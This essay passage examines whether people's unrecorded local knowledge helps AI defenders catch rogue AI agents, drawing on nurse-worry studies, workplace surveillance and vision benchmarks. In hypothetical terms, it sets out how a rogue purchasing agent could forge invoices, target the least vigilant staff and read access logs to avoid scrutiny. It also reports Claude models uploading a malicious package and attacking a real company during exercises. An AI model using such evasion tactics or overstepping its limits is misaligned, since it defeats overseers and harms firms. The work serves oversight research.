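Virology is a more demanding test, because much of the skill comes from years of watching experiments fail. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. The leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even on questions from their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything, but could not ask colleagues or an AI. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), people averaged 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, and every model OpenAI tested did better. By May 2026 even Code World Model, an open model Meta built for programming research, was roughly level with the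 experts, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

Models can learn much of what looked like unwritten laboratory experience from text and pictures. But someone had to describe the failed experiment before a model could diagnose it. The test covers only the part of a virologist's knowledge that can be put into a question, so it doesn't test the ability to notice that something has gone wrong.

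*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on tasks such as growing cells in a physical laboratory over eight weeks in 2025. About half had the best AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

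The trial measured how well AI could teach beginners, not the AI's own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, at least on written tasks. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants who had AI never uploaded a picture, so the model was advising them about cells it could not see. Better models would give better advice, but a person would still have to show them the cells.

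The trial is also a reason not to call a skill tacit too readily. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor.

### What a worried nurse adds

Ward nurses resemble human overseers more than tutors or virologists do. They spend hours near the patient, often notice a problem before instruments show it, and may struggle to explain it to a doctor. For example, a nurse may see that a patient has gone pale or become slightly confused. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of mostly retrospective studies, found 37 signs behind nurses' worry, which often came before any change in vital signs.

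Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed to move to intensive care. The figure was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4. Reviewers who did not know the scores agreed that the patient was getting worse in 77% of the 492 cases the nurses had identified. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often (68%) than the others (79%).

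These figures probably overstate the nurses' accuracy slightly, because a worried nurse nearly always called a doctor or other clinician, and the call itself makes a transfer more likely. Even so, the worry was rarely baseless. In a São Paulo hospital, nurses' worry alone prompted 1,263 of 4,634 calls to the emergency team, according to *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025). Of those patients, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of the patients whose vital signs alone had prompted the call. Six hours before the call, both groups had almost the same score on a standard measure based on vital signs.

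So people on these wards had useful information that the standard score lacked. That information also reached the computer without anyone typing it in, because a worried nurse checks the patient more often and the record shows the time of each check. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* proposes treating such habits as signs of what clinicians know. CONCERN, a system based on this idea, turns the frequency and timing of nurses' checks into an hourly risk score for each patient.

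CONCERN's main trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 patients, with results published in 2025. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trial's own estimate was a 35.6% lower risk of death. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care. Doctors therefore seem to have acted on the scores.

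The trial tested a whole package, including a new display and staff training, so it doesn't show how much the nurses' habits contributed. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, looked at that separately, using the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients in the United States. They tried to predict, 12 hours ahead, who would die or have a cardiac arrest:

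| What the prediction used | Share of these patients it identified | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often staff recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

A program given only how often staff had checked a patient, not what they found, did at least as well as a standard score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Combining the two more than doubled the share of correct alarms compared with vital signs alone, but the combined model still missed 72% of the patients it should have flagged. Some of the extra checks may have been routine for very sick patients, and so reflect a doctor's orders as much as a nurse's unease.

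CONCERN detects that a nurse is worried, but not why. It also depends on nurses continuing to visit the bedside. If a hospital replaced the visits with sensors that took readings every ten minutes, the timing of the readings would no longer indicate whether a nurse was worried.

### Suspicion in the log files

A firm could copy the method. Suppose the warehouse worker is uneasy about the six pallets but says nothing. The worker might still open the delivery record four times in one afternoon, and a colleague might look up the agent's other orders. An AI defender that knew how often staff normally open such records could tell that several people had become curious about the same thing. This would partly provide the missing signal that combines people's separate suspicions, without anyone having to file a report. *When Nurses Worry* cites research showing that nurses don't always raise their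 concerns either.

A rogue AI might read the same log. The purchasing agent would learn which deliveries attract attention, though not what had made the worker suspicious, and in the inspection game even a mediocre clue of that kind halved its risk. Hospitals don't have this problem because an illness doesn't change in response to what nurses write down. A firm using this method would need to keep its working agents from seeing the record of who looked at what.

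An agent could also ask people what they know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that questions one employee after another about what a table of company data means, following up whenever someone names a colleague who might know more. It recovered all the information in 94.9% of 864 trials, often without reaching the one specialist who knew all of it. But the employees were also language models. Real employees forget, get bored, or become suspicious if, for example, purchasing software asks when the site manager goes on holiday. Anyone a rogue AI questions could also report what it asked.

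### Guessing who people are and what they will say

An AI creates no such witnesses when it reads what people have already written, and language models are good at drawing conclusions from that text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess details such as their age, occupation, income and home town. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had worked out the answers used for scoring from much the same comments, so the study shows that a model can match a careful reader, at far lower cost, on facts that a reader could find.

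Models can also link anonymous writing to its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) report that their best method correctly matched up to 68% of accounts when set so that 90% of its matches were correct. The best older method matched almost none. An employee who posts anonymously about strange deliveries at work may therefore soon be identified.

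Predicting what a particular person will say is harder. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer a long social survey as each of them would. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves, compared with 71% for a version given only basic facts such as age, sex and race. An agent with ten years of a person's email would have much more to learn from than a two-hour interview, and today's models are considerably stronger than the ones in these studies.

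### A typical Tuesday and this particular one

The three studies concern people's occupations, writing styles and opinions, which stay much the same for years and leave thousands of traces. But there may be no trace of what somebody saw at the loading door this morning.

Average accuracy hides the difference. Suppose the accounts assistant pays 98 of every 100 invoices from known suppliers without question. A model that always predicts "the assistant will pay" is right 98% of the time. On the morning after the conversation in the car park, it makes the same prediction about the IT supplier's invoice and is wrong. That is the only one of the hundred predictions that could expose the forgery. Ten more years of the assistant's email would not help the model, because the assistant's habits haven't changed and the assistant is acting on new information from that conversation.

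Traces can still improve the agent's odds. Say the director is in a dispute with 2% of the firm's suppliers at any time, and writes curt emails to 60% of those suppliers but to only 20% of the rest. A supplier who gets curt emails then has a 5.8% chance of being in dispute:

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 5.8%

A supplier who gets friendly emails has about a 1% chance of being in dispute. The agent still can't identify which supplier the director has dropped, but it cuts its risk of naming one in dispute from 2% to 1% by forging invoices only from suppliers on friendly terms.

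Knowing people's habits also helps the agent choose whom to deceive. If one assistant queries one invoice in ten and another queries one in a hundred, years of email will show which is which. A careful agent would send its forgeries to the assistant who queries fewer invoices, so the other assistant's private knowledge would not help expose them.

### How well models read their own surroundings

An agent that planned around human observers would need to understand its own situation as well as theirs, including at least whether it was in a test or in the real world. Surprisingly, there is evidence that models can judge the clues about this well but use them poorly.

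Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a hacking exercise. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake had left the real internet open. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had acted under a false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic suggested that "motivated reasoning" had played a part. A longer assessment in September concluded that Claude had tended to explain away the evidence, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

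For that assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the output pointed to a real system for only three of its actions, about 1% of the total. For 72% it had described the output as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it had not considered the question. When security scanners installed its package, it thought they were part of the exercise.

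The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the difference, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question while the original had to raise the matter unprompted. Other tests support the same conclusion, though. Anthropic replayed the moment when Claude was about to commit to the upload, and added evidence that the target was real. Claude then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Claude in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

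The models made different mistakes. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked it because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it later realised that the internet was real.

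Models do recognise some tests correctly. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Every time the newer models took such actions, they had first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the lower figure to predict their behaviour in the real world.

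Human overseers can take some comfort that an agent intent on its task may ignore signs that it is being watched, even when it could interpret them if asked. It would be unwise to count on this, because Claude was trying to finish an exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic also found that this kind of biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models.

The same bias can mislead an AI defender. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught these incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. PyPI's own security systems removed the package without access to Claude's reasoning.

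## Whether sensors, workplace data and lost practice close the gap

Nurses' worry showed up in computer records because they logged each check, and the operations director's quarrel left traces because the director wrote emails. Cameras, microphones and screen recorders can collect things that nobody types. The human advantage could also shrink if people come to know less about the places where they work.

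### Models that can see

Leading AI models now learn about the physical world from pictures as well as text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. They asked, for example, how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it through smell or through movements of the torso. They then tested whether each model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

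The models did as well as another person in 16 of 28 comparisons on emotion and similar matters, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. GPT-4, which had learned from images, accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Gemini had also learned from images but had no successes in those two groups. Overall, though, the models with visual training came closer to people on questions about sight.

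Newer models have replaced all four. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models and still found a large difference in what people and models associate with abstract ideas. This difference hardly matters for a rogue AI, which only needs to know that a cleaner will notice a hot server room. It can learn that from text without knowing what the heat feels like.

An AI defender watching a camera needs to see what a person would see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in 136 groups, each with four versions of one task, and those five models had on average an 86% chance of getting a whole group right four times in a row.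 Across all 18 models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because a question entered the test only if at least one model got it wrong. The selection also favored people, since the researchers kept only questions whose original version at least three out of four people had solved. Even so, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on the full set, while individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original versions.

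*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Three people had all correctly answered each of its 2,876 questions, and the researchers removed questions that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions even with three tries at each, and 27.5% of those about counting. The same model scored 96.8% on a single try in the test by Kelly and colleagues. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions, and neither estimates how often a model would misread an ordinary loading bay.

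The gap is also closing quickly. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra had a 74% chance of getting all 16 answers right, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had a 90% chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. However, more time to think helps less on visual questions than on mathematical ones. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

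### Different eyes, different mistakes

For oversight, the pattern of mistakes is more useful than the scores. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on mathematical questions and most accurate on visual ones, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Across 19 kinds of task, people's accuracy correlated with the models' accuracy at −0.64. In the final test, the models did no better on questions that all four people had solved than on questions that one person had missed. People's mistakes therefore gave little indication of where the models would fail, which is roughly what one would hope for in a second detector.

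The models' mistakes overlapped. In one set of four near-identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while hardly any failed the other three. Three AI defenders from different companies, all watching the same camera, could therefore miss the same half-hidden pallet.

But the warehouse worker's advantage did not depend on counting well. Many of the models' wrong answers were near misses, and a defender that counted five pallets instead of six would still know that servers had arrived. It would miss why the delivery mattered because it didn't know that the firm was leaving the building. A microphone at the lunch table could supply that information, but better image recognition would not.

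### What employers now record

In April 2026, Meta told its staff about software that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of employees in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). The software ran on a list of work-related apps and websites and took occasional screenshots. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that models needed real examples of how people use computers, including how they navigate menus.

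Meta wanted the everyday tacit knowledge that nobody thinks to put in a manual. But screenshots also show organisational context, such as whom someone writes to and which requests they put off.

Other employers collect speech. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses an OpenAI-powered system to analyse customer calls and grade its staff against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King announced headsets with an AI assistant called Patty, which tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. A nearly empty soda fountain is the sort of passing local fact that Hayek thought only the person on the spot would know.

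Older monitoring tools are more widespread. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that thousands of employers monitor where staff are, how productive they are and what they write. Some of the tools can access the cameras in work phones and laptops.

The table compares the main sources of such data. Its entries are rough, because much depends on how a firm sets up each source.

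| Source of data | Human knowledge it can reach | What it tends to miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | Organisational context, working relationships | Anything people say in person | The firm and its software suppliers |
| Meeting and call recorders | Spoken remarks, tone of voice | Lunch, corridors, the car park | The firm or a recording service |
| Keystrokes and screens | Skill at computer work | Why someone hesitated, and everything away from the desk | The employer |
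| Headsets and wearable cameras | What a worker sees, hears and says | Heat, smell, touch, and time off duty | The employer or the device's maker |
| Building cameras | Deliveries and people's movements | What those present make of them | The firm, its landlord or a security company |
| Robots | The position and condition of goods | Places where the robot doesn't go | The operator or the manufacturer |

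Together, these sources could capture some of every kind of private information. But one fact is often not enough for a defender, because the worker's suspicion came from combining two. If cameras record 90% of deliveries like this one and microphones pick up 30% of remarks like the site manager's, a defender with access to both has both facts 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time. Doubling the share of remarks picked up would raise that to 54%.

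The purchasing agent is better placed because it knows what it ordered, so it would know from the remark alone that the delivery will look odd. Recording conversations could therefore help the agent slightly more often than it helps the defender, if both can read the transcripts.

### Who can read the feed

A camera helps a rogue AI only if the AI can see the footage. If the landlord runs the cameras at the loading door and keeps the recordings on a separate system, the AI purchasing agent learns nothing from them, but an investigator can still ask the landlord for a copy. Split ownership therefore makes a rogue AI easier to detect, though it is a nuisance in ordinary business.

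Such barriers can fail without anyone attacking them. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reports that Meta halted its recording scheme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, which included private conversations. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, dates the pause to June. Nobody has reported that an AI agent read any of the data, but an agent with an ordinary employee's access might have been able to, even though Meta had not intended ordinary employees to see it.

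Data also leaves the employer. Bussewitz describes a university investigation which found that some common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal details to hundreds of outside companies without clearly saying so. Although a list of names would not reveal what the director said in the car park, it could help an adversary choose whom to write to.

An AI that can alter a sensor feed is more dangerous than one that can only read it. The operators at Natanz saw normal readings because Stuxnet was replaying them. A firm that replaces its night guard with cameras takes on the same risk, because it loses someone who could walk over and feel the warm air coming out of the server room.

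### People who stop learning

Sensors bring AI closer to what people know, while people may put less effort into learning because AI already gives them the answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process mathematically. It distinguishes general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient.

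In the model, effort spent on one's own problem also adds a little to what everyone knows. People ignore that benefit to others when deciding how hard to try. The stock of general knowledge, *X*, then changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *λIe*) + Σ²

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

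For example, let *X* be 5 and Σ² be 0.1. If people's effort adds 5, the sum is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, and its inverse is 5, so *X* stays the same. Now suppose an AI system starts giving good advice on individual problems, and people halve their effort. *X* falls to about 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle near 3.9 if effort stayed at that level. But in the model, general knowledge makes effort on one's own problem worthwhile, so as *X* falls, people reduce their effort further, which lowers *X* again.

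Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, effort *e* has a cost of *e*^α/α, and total collapse becomes a stable outcome when α is below 1.25. At that threshold, halving the reward for a little extra effort makes people cut their effort to a sixteenth. At α = 2, they would only halve it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with compulsory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

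### What the model means for a witness

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their model that the AI's advice is honest, and they were not writing about rogue AI. If the advice can be dishonest, their model implies that people who rely on it may have too little knowledge of their own to check it. In the model, how well someone understands their own situation is the sum of what they knew to begin with, what they learn for themselves and what the AI tells them. For example, a warehouse supervisor might start with knowledge worth 1 and learn another 4, for a total of 5. A good AI assistant adds 6 but reduces the supervisor's own learning to 1, so the total rises to 8 and the supervisor makes better decisions. If the assistant then starts lying and the supervisor notices, the supervisor has only 2 of the original 5 left to check it with. A supervisor who doesn't notice is even worse off.

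The collapse is less relevant to the warehouse. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, but it takes little general knowledge to find it odd that a firm is filling a building it is about to leave. The assumption fits the moderator of DseWiki better, because knowing the site well was not enough without the general knowledge that AI agents might post on other people's websites.

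The gloomiest reading is open to doubt for several reasons. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has estimated. The best evidence of a decline is that people asked about a quarter fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But some of those discussions may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also use the time they save to learn something else. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody in it grows old and teaches the young.

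In a workplace, the last objection can support either side. The payroll clerk with twenty years' experience still knows what a made-up timesheet looks like and could teach a newcomer. But Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level work and so stop novices from learning from experts. If software handles all the routine timesheets, the clerk may have no newcomer to teach.

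### Rusty skills and empty buildings

Limited evidence suggests that individuals lose skill. In a small, short experiment that Kallel and El Louadi discuss, people who had written essays with a language model did worse when they later wrote without one than people who had never used one.

Researchers have documented over-trust in automation for longer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its mistaken prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had information that would have exposed the mistake. Pilots have extensive training and strong reasons to pay attention, so office staff are unlikely to do better. The article recommends regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

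Practice would help the payroll clerk, whose advantage is a skill, but it would do little for the accounts assistant, who caught the forged invoice by remembering a conversation. People lose that kind of advantage when they are no longer there to have the conversations.

Firms have reasons to reduce the number of people present. In an internal memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it. Those employees would see mainly what the agents showed them. When fewer people pass a warehouse's loading door, there are fewer chances for somebody to notice something wrong, and in a fully automated building nobody is there to notice.

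Remote work has a similar effect on conversation. Colleagues who never meet in person tell each other nearly everything through software that could record it. Moving a team out of the office can therefore turn conversations that would have stayed off the network, such as a chat in the car park, into data without anyone installing a sensor.

### Why the gap may not close

New facts keep arriving, and even when they are recorded quickly, only the people present know them for a short period. Recording can also create private information by leading people to keep things off the record. More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's recording scheme, partly out of concern that it might capture passwords and immigration documents. In June the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while they handled something sensitive. Staff who dislike having their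 meetings recorded may also save their franker remarks for unrecorded conversations.

A rogue AI would not have access to remarks made while recording was paused, though the records would show when someone had paused it. Heavy surveillance could also make staff feel spied on and less willing to report things like a strange-looking delivery.

More data also makes AI defenders better, and how they use it matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues mathematically analysed what happens when AI systems pool people's beliefs and feed them back. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every setting studied, but replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. By analogy, a defender trained on one warehouse's data might detect things that a general model serving thousands of firms would average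 out. It would still need people to tell it about things its data doesn't record, such as what happened at lunch.

The two trends may combine badly. If sensors give the AI defenders the knowledge staff used to have, the firm loses little when staff stop paying attention. But if the working agents can read the same sensors, they gain that knowledge too, and the firm no longer has attentive staff as an independent check on them.

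### Keeping some things offline

A firm could respond by deliberately leaving some information unrecorded, but whether this is worthwhile depends on which information it leaves out. For example, a firm might face a 5% chance each year of a rogue AI scheme that would cost it £500,000.

One option is a weekly half-hour meeting without phones or laptops, where 20 staff tell each other what is going on. At £30 an hour for 50 weeks, it costs 20 × 0.5 × £30 × 50 = £15,000 a year. If there is a 5% chance each year of a scheme that would cost £500,000, and the meeting raises the chance of catching it in time by ten percentage points, the meeting saves an average of 0.05 × 0.10 × £500,000 = £2,500 a year. At those odds, it pays for itself only if a scheme would cost more than £3 million. If the staff would meet anyway, the only drawback is having no transcript.

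Another option is to confirm large payments face to face. With 200 payments a year and five minutes of two people's time for each, this costs about £1,000. If it raises the chance of catching a scheme by 30 percentage points, the average saving is £7,500. The numbers are invented, but in this example it is better to use offline information at the few points where an agent could do great damage than to keep whole areas of work off the record.

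The information can be unrelated to the business. Two managers could agree on a password during a walk and use it to confirm unusual requests, much as the Ferrari executive used the title of a book. Keeping the password secret deprives nobody of useful information, whereas hiding the firm's plans from its software also hides them from the AI defenders and from colleagues who need them.

Such secrets leak. If each person who knows the password has a 5% chance per month of typing it somewhere or saying it near a live microphone, a password shared by two people has about a 10% chance of leaking in a month, and one shared by ten people has about a 40% chance. The firm would have to keep the group small and change the password often, and would rarely find out whether an agent had learned it.

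### A quantity nobody tracks

Nobody has directly measured how much people's private information adds to AI defenders' detection of rogue AI, or whether that amount is rising or falling. Tests of eyesight, counts of monitoring software and activity on public forums each cover one part of it, but there is no accepted way to combine them. Even two firms with the same cameras could differ greatly in how much their people's private information adds, if the purchasing agent can see the pictures at only one of them.

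A firm could estimate how much its staff add to detection by running staged tests, much as companies do with simulated phishing. Each year it could stage some odd but harmless events, such as an unexplained delivery or an instruction that contradicts something a manager has said in person. It would then calculate the share of events that staff reported and the AI defenders missed. If that share fell from 20% to 5%, the human contribution would have shrunk by three-quarters.

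Detecting even a fall this large with reasonable confidence would take about 75 staged events in each year compared. That is more than one a week, so many staff would soon assume that any strange delivery was another test.
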